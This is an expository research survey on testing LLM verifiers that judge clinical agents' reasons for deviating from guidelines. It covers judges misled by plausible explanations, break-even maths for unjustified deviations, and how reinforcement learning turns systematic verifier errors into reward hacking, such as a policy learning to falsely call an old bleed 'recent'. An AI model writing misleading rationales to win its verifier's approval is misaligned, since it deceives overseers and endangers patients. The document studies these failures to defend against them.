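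A single program gives one route to each answer, but clinicians can reach the same decision by different routes. The system in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, called GUIDER, generates four plausible routes through the guideline for each case. It gives more weight to those that cover more of a reference route, and measures how many words they share with the policy model's reasoning. The reward is:

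reward = answer + 0.2 × answer × overlap

The answer term is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so good reasoning earns nothing when it leads to a wrong answer. Language models act as judges only in the evaluation.

Persuasive writing does little to raise a word-overlap score, but the score is a crude measure of meaning. GUIDER's basic measure divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both texts. Suppose the guideline route reads "recent major bleed, withhold anticoagulant". "Old major bleed, withhold anticoagulant" scores 4/6, or 0.67, although it changes when the bleed happened. "Recent serious haemorrhage, stop anticoagulant" means almost the same as the original but scores only 2/8, or 0.25.

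GUIDER's experiments also show that a model can follow guideline reasoning more closely and still get fewer answers right. Teaching a model to copy reference routes as well as answers raised its guideline adherence score from 53.1 to 71.3 but lowered its accuracy from 78.0 to 64.0. GUIDER scored 73.5 on adherence and 82.5 on accuracy.

The radiology system, MedGuideX and GUIDER all take their correct answers from guidelines. They can reward an exception that the guideline spells out but would mark any other justified deviation as wrong.

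Nagar and colleagues instead used what happened to real patients to build the reward. They split each hospital record partway through the stay and gave the policy model only the earlier part. A language model with access to the whole record wrote a question, a reference answer and a rubric, based partly on what the care team did next. Each rubric criterion had a weight from −10 to +10, with negative weights for unsafe behaviour. A judge decided which criteria applied, and the reward was the sum of their weights divided by the sum of all the positive weights, limited to the range 0 to 1.

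This method could reward a justified deviation, because its reference is the care the patient received. If patient A's doctors had waited before restarting the anticoagulant, a response could get credit for waiting. But their choice may have been wrong or based on something they learned later. Nagar and colleagues required every question to be answerable from the earlier part of the record, and excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years. The exclusion removes some cases of bad care, but a good outcome does not prove that each decision was right.

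The judge also agreed with clinicians on only 76.7% of verdicts on individual criteria across 230 cases. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. Nagar and colleagues call this substantial, but it is moderate on the scale they cite.

The trained model met more of the criteria than GPT-5, and its answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. The researchers think the rubric encouraged it to list every clinical step. Orthopaedic surgeons preferred its answers to GPT-5's in 85.6% of blinded comparisons, but family doctors preferred them in 48.0%. Some of the family doctors objected to exhaustive lists of tests. A rubric that mostly adds points for what an answer mentions may reward a deviation rationale for listing every possible reason, including weak ones.

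### Separating the rationale from the decision

Another option is to stop the rationale from influencing the decision at all. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) does this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the system chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. A language model trained on clinicians' decisions proposes eight options, which may include duplicates. A numerical model trained on whether patients survived then picks the one with the best estimated outcome, preferring options on which its estimates agree.

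After the treatment is chosen, a separately trained language model writes the rationale from that treatment and the patient's recent measurements. Nothing it writes can change the treatment, so a judge could reward the model for persuasive writing without making any treatment more likely to be chosen.

The system's decisions for 500 test patients had an estimated value 0.214 higher than clinicians' decisions on a scale from −1 to 1 (confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). These estimates come from past records, and at a second hospital the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

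Separating the decision from the rationale protects the decision, but the rationale can still be false. The rationale model learned from explanations that another model had generated for clinicians' past decisions, and it will explain any treatment it is given. Pei and colleagues describe its output as a justification for review rather than an account of how the system chose the treatment. A fluent explanation of a bad choice could mislead the doctor.

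The designer also needs another way to teach the agent when to deviate. Survival can do this in intensive care, where the outcome is usually known within days and the same few treatments recur thousands of times. It would be much harder to use for patient B, whose risk of stroke is spread over years.

### When an unjustified deviation pays

If the verdict does affect which actions training reinforces, a short calculation shows how accurate the verifier has to be. Suppose following the guideline earns nothing extra, while deviating brings the agent a benefit b. The benefit might come from another part of the reward, such as a bonus for simpler treatment plans. Deviating also costs a penalty L unless the verifier accepts the reason, which happens with probability q. The average gain from deviating is:

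gain = b − (1 − q) × L

Deviating from the guideline raises the agent's average reward when q, the probability that the verifier accepts its justification, is greater than 1 − b/L. Here b is the agent's gain from deviating, and L is the penalty if the verifier rejects the justification. With b = 0.3 and L = 1, the threshold is 0.7. For unjustified deviations, q is the verifier's false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.5, the agent loses 0.2 on average by deviating, so training would discourage unjustified deviations. At 0.9, it gains 0.2, so training would encourage them, even though the penalty is the same.

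Raising the penalty helps only up to a point, because the verifier also rejects some good reasons. The next table assumes that it accepts 95% of justified deviations and that b is always 0.3.

| Penalty L | Threshold for q | Justified, q = 0.95 | Unjustified, q = 0.5 | Unjustified, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | +0.25 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.925 | +0.10 | −1.70 | −0.10 |
| 8 | 0.96 | −0.10 | −3.70 | −0.50 |

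With a false-positive rate of 0.9, only penalties between 3 and 6 reward justified deviations while discouraging unjustified ones. Above 6, the agent does best by always following the guideline, which defeats the purpose of letting it explain exceptions. If the verifier accepted good and bad reasons equally often, no penalty would do both.

An average false-positive rate can also hide the problem. Suppose the verifier accepts one way of wording a false reason 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If a test set contains equal numbers of each, the measured rate is 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7. But the agent chooses its own wording, and training will favour the one the verifier accepts more often. The designer therefore needs to know the false-positive rate for the most successful wording the agent is likely to find.

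Spot checks can restore some of the missing downside. Suppose clinicians review a share of the accepted deviations, always judge them correctly, and impose a penalty of 5 on unjustified ones. With L = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.9, checking just over 4.4% of accepted deviations would make unjustified ones unprofitable on average. But the signal would be patchy. If the agent made 16 unjustified attempts at one case and clinicians checked a random 5% of accepted deviations, there would be about a 48% chance that none of the 16 was checked.

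### Writers and assessors in health insurance

The nearest real-world equivalent is prior authorisation, in which an American insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. The doctor's office explains why the patient needs the treatment, and the insurer compares the request with its coverage rules. TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts* summarises a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, in which healthcare providers described using AI to draft justifications and appeals, while insurers used it to sort requests and support decisions. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, is also testing AI in the approval process for several services.

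Language models already write these justifications well. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three commercial models wrote letters for 45 physician-validated scenarios, and all three averaged above 97% on a scoring rubric. The evaluation detected no invented clinical facts. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than GPT-4o mainly because it anticipated insurers' possible reasons for refusal, especially rules that patients must try other treatments first. Anticipating objections helps patients with genuine cases, but an agent would need the same skill to get a weak case past a verifier.

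In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that handles providers' billing, explains that software approves simple requests automatically and sends others for human review. Providers don't know the software's criteria, so they try to infer them from its decisions. Sutter also says that physicians are not reviewing a random sample of the automatic approvals. If so, a clinician might never see a false justification that satisfied the software, whereas a true one that failed would get human review.

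Some evidence suggests that payment already influences what AI tools record. A Blue Cross Blue Shield analysis, cited in CNA's *US insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle*, said that at least $2.3 billion of spending "may be tied" to more aggressive, AI-assisted billing codes. Insurers have an interest in this conclusion, and TechTarget notes that the tools also help providers record patients' conditions more completely. As with the British exception payments, we cannot tell better records from false ones from totals alone.

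None of these sources traces a justification from the model that wrote it to the model that assessed it, or measures how often false ones succeed. Health Care Uncovered's *New Report*, from a group campaigning against insurers' use of AI, cites patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries that cover writing, deciding and appealing requests, but acknowledges that patents do not prove deployment. Researchers could measure how often false justifications succeed in a simulation such as *CHI-Bench* (2026), where AI agents can act as the clinic or the insurer and the two workflows share cases and documents.

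## Testing whether wording changes the verifier's verdict

Since training favours the wording that the verifier accepts most often, the designer should find out before training how much wording affects the verdict. One way is to show the verifier the same case and the same action several times, changing only the rationale.

### One case, four rationales

For each labelled deviation, the designer keeps the record and the action fixed and prepares four versions of the accompanying text. The table shows the four versions for patient B, who bled six years ago and should receive an anticoagulant.

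| Version | What the verifier reads besides the record and the action |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Plain | "In view of a recent major bleed, the danger of further haemorrhage outweighs the protection against stroke that treatment would offer." |
| Generic | "After careful review of the history and all relevant factors, withholding treatment is the most appropriate course." |
| Mismatched | "Kidney function has fallen too far for metformin to be safe." |

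The generic version shows whether the verifier responds to the mere presence of an explanation. The mismatched version shows whether the explanation's content affects the verdict. The designer should take the mismatched text from a decision about a different drug, here one for diabetes. A sentence about another patient refusing anticoagulants would look like a specific reason for withholding them from B, so the control would become a second plain rationale.

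Changing the rationale can change the correct label, because two of the three tests for a justified deviation concern the stated reason. For example, rejecting a right action defended with a sentence about metformin is not an error. No wording can justify a wrong action, so the verifier should reject B's case in all four versions. For right actions, the useful comparison is between no rationale and one that is true and sufficient.

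The test also needs plenty of wrong actions. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of how clinical models answer when information is missing, clinicians checked a judge model on sets of 120 and 90 responses. These sets contained too few unsafe responses to estimate how many the judge would catch, so the researchers added 72 responses chosen to include more of them.

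A rough calculation suggests that 200 wrong deviations are enough. Suppose that adding a plain rationale to each changes 30 verdicts from "reject" to "accept" and 6 from "accept" to "reject". The false-positive rate then rises by 12 percentage points (24 in 200), with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 18. With only 50 wrong deviations and the same proportions, the interval would be about 1 to 23 points, which is too wide to be of much use.

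### Fourteen judges and 250 image questions

The most thorough test of this kind is JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), a benchmark that Anglin Cai and colleagues built for *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Its 250 questions cover medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. Each judge model saw the image, the question and a proposed answer, but no reference answer, and chose one of four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers counted the two "incorrect" labels as rejections.

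The main set has 180 questions, 96 with wrong answers and 84 with right ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, produced the answers and most of the explanations. In the plain condition, it justified the given answer in 80 to 100 words and was told not to invent visual details. In a second condition, judges read the step-by-step reasoning the model had produced with its answer. In a third, the model rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to experts. The two controls were a generic text about "key visual elements" and reasoning taken from another question in the same domain.

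These are the average rejection rates across the 14 judges:

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic (control) | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched (control) | 74.5% | 54.0% |

A plain explanation raised the verifier's acceptance of wrong answers by 12.7 points, from 57.6% to 70.3%. Deliberate persuasion did no better. Three language models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each technique added, and their ratings did not correlate with how well the technique worked. Threats had the most rhetoric and a dense list of information the least, yet they raised acceptance by similar amounts, 15.2 and 14.4 points. A filter that looks for manipulative language in an agent's rationales would therefore miss most of the problem.

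In the controls, generic text made judges slightly stricter and mismatched text made them much stricter, which suggests that verdicts depend on whether the explanation specifically supports the answer. When a plausible explanation was added, judges accepted 36 to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. With generic text the figure was 10%, which gives a rough idea of how often these verdicts change for other reasons.

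Persuasive explanations can mislead judges even on questions the judges can answer themselves. The remaining 70 JUPE questions are easy items paired with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly on their own, but persuasive explanations lowered their rejection rate for the wrong answers from 84% to 77%. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% correctly, and its rejection rate still fell by 7.2 percentage points.

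In further experiments on a separate set of everyday photographs, a plain explanation lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 73.0% to 57.5%. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, the rate fell to 50.3%. The box marked a real object, but it was the wrong one. A clinical rationale could similarly cite a real entry in the record that does not support the decision, so the test should include a version with such a citation.

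The other experiment merged the answer and explanation into one response. Among six open models, this increased the effect of a plain explanation on ratings of wrong answers from 14 to 23 points on a 100-point scale. Designers can avoid this increase by giving the verifier the action and the rationale in separate fields.

### Leniency and the ability to tell right from wrong

The judges also rejected fewer right answers when they saw explanations. To find out whether the judges had become more lenient or their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had changed, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty.

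Discriminability (d') and the decision criterion (c) are based on a model in which the judge forms an impression of how correct each answer looks and accepts every answer above a cut-off. Right answers look better than wrong ones on average, but the two groups overlap. d' is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in units of their spread. c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A lower c means that the judge accepts more answers of both kinds.

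If W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R is the share of right answers that it rejects, then:

c = ½ × [z(W) + z(R)]

d' = z(W) − z(R)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about −1 for 16% and about +1 for 84%. Applied to the average rates in the table:

| | z(W) | z(R) | c | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.192 | −0.729 | −0.46 | 0.54 |
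| Plain explanation | −0.533 | −1.146 | −0.84 | 0.61 |

The cut-off moved a long way while the distance between the groups hardly changed, so the judges became more lenient but no better at telling right from wrong. Cai and colleagues got a similar result when they calculated the changes for each judge and averaged them. The criterion fell by 0.39 (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.50). Discriminability rose by 0.04 (confidence interval −0.16 to +0.26), so the data are compatible with a small change either way.

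The judges were also weak to begin with. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a judge with a d' of 0.54 would be correct only about 61% of the time, even at the best possible cut-off.

The direction of c can differ between papers, which matters when comparing them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same theory to models that audit recommendations, but in that paper a more negative c means a stronger tendency to reject.

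A designer who looked only at overall accuracy would have noticed almost no problem. Accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges' extra mistakes on wrong answers were nearly offset by fewer mistakes on right ones. One judge, Gemma 3 27B, became more accurate overall while catching fewer wrong answers.

The problem could be even harder to see in clinical data. Suppose 94 of every 100 deviations are right, close to the share that peer reviewers accepted in the 2010 study of medical exceptions. At JUPE's average rates, adding plain explanations would raise the verifier's accuracy from about 75% to 84%, but the verifier would miss 70% of the wrong deviations instead of 58%. Results for right and wrong actions therefore have to stay separate.

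### Medical images and two exceptions

The effect was a little smaller for medical images than for the whole set. Judges rejected 36.5% of wrong answers about scans and other medical images when there was no explanation, 27.1% with a plain explanation, and 26.1% with a persuasive one. They rejected 24.8% of right answers without an explanation and 13.8% with a plain one. Judging from the percentages, the sample had only 47 wrong answers and 30 right ones.

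They also varied widely between judges. With plain explanations, InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, rejected 10.6% of wrong medical answers, down from 36.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger Google model, rejected 74.5%, up from 59.6%.

Across the main set, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna were the only two judges that rejected more wrong answers when explanations accompanied them, apparently for different reasons. Gemini became slightly stricter when any text accompanied the answer, including the generic text, so the content of a relevant explanation made little difference to its criterion. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its d' rose by 0.50 with plain explanations and by 0.29 with the generic text, which contains no information about the image, so good reasons in the explanations can't account for all of the improvement.

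Choosing one of these two models may not be enough, because a judge that resists explanations on one kind of material may not resist them on another. On the photographs, plain explanations reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 92.5% to 90.8%. Those drops are small, and smaller than most other judges'. Changing the judge's instructions also helped some models but not others.

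### From images to patient records

JUPE shows that a judge given the evidence can still accept a text that contradicts it, and that writing such a text takes no special skill in persuasion. Both findings matter for clinical verifiers, which also receive the evidence and the argument together.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. The judges answered only 52.1% of the main questions correctly, and some of them may rely on text because they read images poorly. A clinical verifier mostly reads text, and checking a date in a note may be easier for it than judging a shadow on a scan, but it may have to find that date among thousands of entries. The JUPE judges also ran at the lowest reasoning setting available, so a verifier that works through the record at length could behave differently.

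An explanation of an image gives the judge no evidence that the image lacks, so it never justifies a more lenient verdict. A clinical rationale, however, can add evidence, such as a refusal that the patient voiced a minute ago. A verifier that accepts more right deviations after reading such rationales may be doing its job. The designer should worry if it accepts more wrong ones.

JUPE also tested 11 judges with blank images in place of the real ones. When answers came without an explanation, the judges rejected 59.9% of wrong answers and 54.3% of right ones, so they could barely tell them apart. When answers came with plain explanations, the judges rejected only 37.1% of wrong answers and 29.6% of right ones. A verifier that reads only the rationale, without the record, is in much the same position with patients A and B.

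Evidence from text alone suggests the same but is more limited. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes a response about a patient with a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urethral opening. The response used true facts from the case to justify reassurance and no further imaging. A physician marked this as misdirected because the next step should have considered tests of urination, possible surgery and follow-up imaging. Each sentence sounded reasonable, but the facts only weakly supported the recommendation. The paper argues that judges accept too much reasoning of this kind because they miss that gap. This is a single illustrative case, so it doesn't show how often judges make this error.

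In broader research on AI agents, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that unsupported claims in an agent's reasoning swayed judges more than stylistic changes did.

Longer text may not always help the agent. *Beyond Accuracy* hypothesizes that longer records of an agent's steps make an overseer more suspicious, because each added step gives it something else to doubt. A test should therefore include short and long versions of the same rationale. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) describes experiments that insert true but irrelevant statements into a chain of reasoning, then make them false, for instance by changing "365 days" to "100 days". In a clinical test, the same method could distinguish a verifier that detects false facts from one that only detects when a text stops making sense.

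### Whether the rationales help anyone catch errors

Besides measuring the verifier, the test data can be used to assess whether the policy model's rationales help a reader spot wrong decisions. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls this error verifiability and proposes a measure for it, v_bal.

A rater first judges each answer without its justification. The answers are then sorted into four groups by whether they are right or wrong and whether the rater accepted or rejected them. Next, the rater judges the answers with their justifications. The measure, v_bal, is the share of these second judgements that are correct, averaged across the four groups with equal weight. A rater that accepts every answer at this stage scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right ones, so its v_bal is 0.5, no better than guessing.

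Suppose a verifier reads an agent's rationales and then catches 20% of the wrong deviations it had first accepted. It still rejects 60% of the wrong ones it had rejected, accepts 70% of the right ones it had rejected, and still accepts 98% of the right ones it had accepted. Then:

v_bal = (0.20 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.98) / 4 = 0.62

The average over the two groups of wrong deviations is only 0.40, although this looks like a modest success. For a clinical agent, the results for those two groups are worth reporting on their own.

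Zhu and colleagues tested models on mathematics and general knowledge, with three language models as raters. More accurate models tended to score lower on v_bal, mainly because their justifications for wrong answers made the errors harder to catch. The researchers also followed two small open models through training. For one, raters that read the justifications caught 71.7% of the wrong mathematics answers they had first accepted, but only 60.2% after the model was trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made all the justifications more fluent, including the wrong ones.

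Rewriting the justifications in a clearer or simpler style didn't reliably help. On factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones in the text did help. This raised v_bal by between 0.026 and 0.086 for all three models on both sets of questions where the researchers tried it.

In a small study by Zhu and colleagues, 19 students judged 83.6% of mathematics answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. The difference is too small to show that justifications do harm, but they clearly didn't help much. The study did not test medical questions. The researchers also let the raters reason before judging an answer alone but not before judging it with a justification, because the raters' judgments agreed best with the students' under those settings. A test meant to isolate the effect of the justification should use the same setting for both.

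### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A verifier can pass the paired test and still be unreliable if it reaches its verdicts for the wrong reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, using pairs of responses that experts had compared in writing. They broke each expert's explanation into separate reasons, asked a judge model to list its own reasons before its verdict, and had another model match the two lists one to one. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the share of the expert's reasons that the judge also gave, averaged over all comparisons.

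In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both chose the response that the expert preferred. The larger model, o3, identified that the other response broke the limit and never named the product, and it matched three of the expert's four reasons. o3-mini cited the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, and matched none of the expert's reasons. Across the whole benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models tested had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

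A judge may score low because it used good reasons that the expert didn't write down. The benchmark also covers general conversation, code and science rather than patient care. But the method is easy to adapt, since the clinicians who labelled the deviations can record the reasons for their labels. For patient B, they might write that the bleed was six years ago, haemoglobin is stable and the stroke risk is high enough to treat.

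Suppose the verifier rejects B's rationale because it cites no guideline. The verdict is right, but the verifier's reason matches none of the clinicians' three, and the agent could get the rationale accepted by adding a citation. Wang and colleagues also found that rewarding judges in training for matching reasons as well as verdicts raised consistency from 25% to 37%, so the clinicians' reasons have some use in training the verifier as well as testing it.

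### Agreement with physicians without their caution

The usual way to validate a medical judge is to compare its verdicts with those of physicians. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Five language models answered 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use, and ten physicians and nine language models rated the answers.

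Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine on 200 questions that all ten had rated. Chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten. The confidence intervals overlap, but they note that this does not establish equivalence.

The judges abstained much less often than the physicians, who could do so if they lacked the expertise to rate an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall, and the two that agreed best with physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained.

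Those two models also served as judges in JUPE, where a plain explanation reduced Gemini 3 Flash's rejection rate for wrong answers from 40.6% to 33.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini's from 17.7% to 13.5%. The tasks differ too much to compare levels between the two studies, but together they show that a judge's good agreement with physicians on short answers is weak evidence of how it will respond to an argument.

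Philipp and colleagues also found that four of five judges rated their own model's answers more favourably than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. It would therefore be unwise to use the same model as policy and verifier, or to test a verifier only on rationales from its own model family.

### Results that should stop a deployment

No validated pass mark exists for a verifier of clinical deviations, so the limits below are partly a matter of judgement. The designer should set them before running the test.

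If the verdict will be used in the reward, the first limit on the verifier's acceptance rate is the break-even point from the previous section. With a benefit of 0.3 and a penalty of 1, the agent gains on average from unjustified deviations once the verifier accepts more than 70% of them. JUPE's judges accepted 57.6% of wrong answers without an explanation and 70.3% with a plain one. A clinical verifier with the same rates would discourage wrong deviations when it saw only the action and barely reward them when the agent added an ordinary explanation. The designer should compare the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval for the acceptance rate, using the version of the rationale that the verifier accepts most often.

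If the verifier will instead approve real decisions, there is no such formula, and clinicians would have to decide how many wrong deviations per hundred they can tolerate. They should tolerate fewer when the deviation is withholding anticoagulants than when it is delaying a vitamin test.

Deployment should also stop if rationales increase the acceptance of wrong deviations and d' does not rise, because the verifier has then become more lenient without becoming better informed. A stricter threshold for acceptance may not be enough to fix this. If the JUPE judges had accepted only answers they called "definitely correct", they would still have accepted 41.2% of wrong answers with a plain explanation, compared with 32.7% without one. A simpler option is to withhold the rationale from the verifier, though this also withholds any true information the rationale contains.

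To check whether the verifier uses the record, the designer can pair the sentence about a "recent major bleed" with patient A's record and then with patient B's. The verifier should reject the sentence with B's record because B's bleed was six years ago. With A's record, it could reasonably accept the sentence or answer "uncertain". If it accepts the sentence at about the same rate with both records over many such pairs, the record isn't influencing the verdict, and the system should not go into use however well it scores elsewhere. Nor should it go into use if the verifier rejects the accurate "major bleed six years ago" for B but accepts the false "recent", because training would then reward the false statement.

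The verifier should also answer "uncertain" on a reasonable share of the cases that clinicians could not settle. If it never does, it will confidently reward or penalize contested decisions like A's, which should go to a clinician instead.

Results are more useful when reported by type of reason. According to *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), a judge that reliably checks whether evidence supports a diagnosis may fail to check whether a treatment's timing is right. None of the 49 studies in that review tested these kinds of reasoning separately. The dispute about patient A is almost entirely about timing, so a good average score on reasons involving allergies and test results would be little reassurance.

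Finally, a pass applies only to the model and instructions that the designer tested. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs whose accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. Yet a longer, more detailed prompt cut the rate of lenient verdicts from 81.3% to 52.4%, and changing the model shifted it by 23 points on average. An update that leaves the verifier's accuracy unchanged could therefore change how many bad reasons it accepts, so the designer should rerun the whole test after every update. A pass also covers only the wordings tested, and an agent in training will try others.

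## Training against the verifier and noticing when it is fooled

During training, the policy model writes thousands of new rationales, and the algorithm reinforces those that the verifier accepts. A weakness that affects few verdicts at first can come to affect most of them, even if the verifier never changes.

### How a fixed weakness becomes a habit

The training algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same case. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026, *Rate or Fate?*). Training then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

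Suppose the model makes eight attempts at patient B's case, and all eight withhold the anticoagulant. The verifier accepts the two that describe the six-year-old bleed as "recent", scoring them 1, and rejects the six that give the true date, scoring them 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each false rationale therefore gets a normalized score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each accurate one gets −0.58.

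Some rounds later, seven of the eight attempts include "recent". Each of these now gets only +0.38, but the one accurate rationale gets −2.65, so training penalizes accurate rationales most when they have become rare. Once all eight include "recent", every score equals the average, so the algorithm learns nothing more from this case and the model keeps making the false claim.

Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training can amplify only what the model already writes occasionally, because it can't score an attempt the model never makes. That offers little protection here, since "recent" is an ordinary word in medical notes and any model will sometimes use it loosely.

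Not every verifier error has this effect. Rad and colleagues show mathematically that if errors are random, training still moves towards right answers as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The errors slow learning but don't change the end result. They found the same in experiments on Python programming with artificial errors in the reward. By this reasoning, even a verifier that accepted 95% of justified deviations and 90% of unjustified ones would eventually teach the agent to prefer justified ones.

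The reasoning fails for language-model verifiers because their errors depend on the text they check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on verifier errors, calls such errors systematic because something in the response, such as a certain word or layout, triggers them. The policy model can exploit a systematic false positive if it writes the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A verifier that overlooks a false "recent" makes this kind of error.

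*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference on arithmetic problems by adding one flaw at a time to a perfect checker. With moderate random errors, models learned more slowly but reached about the same accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, accuracy stalled below the normal level. By about training step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave.

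In another version, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly correct reasoning, and their accuracy levelled off too early. When it was "python", they began to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen. A model's accuracy could collapse even if the checker had accepted very few wrong answers at first. The designer therefore has to keep measuring the false-positive rate during training, with the paired test's result as the starting value.

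### When acceptance rises and care does not

A short formula, which Zhou uses for mathematics answers, shows what the acceptance rate can hide. Let a be the share of the agent's deviations that are truly justified, FPR the verifier's false-positive rate, and FNR the share of justified deviations that it rejects. The verifier accepts most of the justified deviations and some of the unjustified ones:

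acceptance = a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR

Subtracting a gives the gap between acceptance and truth:

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

The table works this out for an agent before training and for two possible results of training.

| | Truly justified (a) | FNR | FPR | Acceptance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 69% | 9 points |
| After training, same decisions | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 93% | 33 points |
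| After training, worse decisions | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 92% | 52 points |

In the second row, acceptance has risen by 24 points, but no patient has received better care. In the third, the agent has also learned to deviate when it should not, and acceptance is only one point lower, so someone watching only the reward could not tell the two agents apart.

Since FPR cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, so an agent that is usually right has less room to inflate its score. But a small gap does not prove that the verifier is good, because the two kinds of error can cancel out. If 94% of deviations are justified and the verifier has the error rates in the last two rows, the gap is 0.7 points, even though the verifier accepts nine in ten of the unjustified deviations. The designer should therefore track FPR as well as the gap.

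### Zhou's self-play experiment

In Zhou's main experiment, one small model, Qwen3-4B, both answered school mathematics questions and judged the answers. It wrote four answers to each training question, and training then made accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Two rounds of this training raised acceptance from 72% to 94% on 1,319 test questions, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers at the start and 91% at the end.

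Zhou gave the same answers to judges that had played no part in the training. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen model. The model had therefore learned more than the quirks of its own judge. A panel of all three model families still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Making a judge commit to its own answer first worked far better.

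Zhou then replaced the judge's verdict with an exact match to the known answer and kept the algorithm and data the same. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance and the truth barely changed. The judge's reward therefore caused the inflation, not the training method alone.

The convincing wrong answers were hard to spot by their style. They were shorter on average than the wrong answers that had fooled the judge before training, and they were neatly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic. A filter for long or flowery rationales would not catch clinical justifications written the same way.

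The gap would be smaller for a capable agent, since Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning. When the models could reason at length, they were right 76 to 88% of the time, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. Even so, in one of these tests the judge accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers. There was no inflation on a set of factual questions that the model mostly answered correctly.

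Whether the inflation appears also depends partly on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a Gemma model, three runs showed it and two did not. A designer who sees no inflation in the first training run may still see it in the next.

Zhou also found a way to detect the problem before training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and the judge picked the one it rated highest. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the chosen programs' actual pass rate on tests grew from 20 percentage points with one program per problem to 59 with 16. The pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

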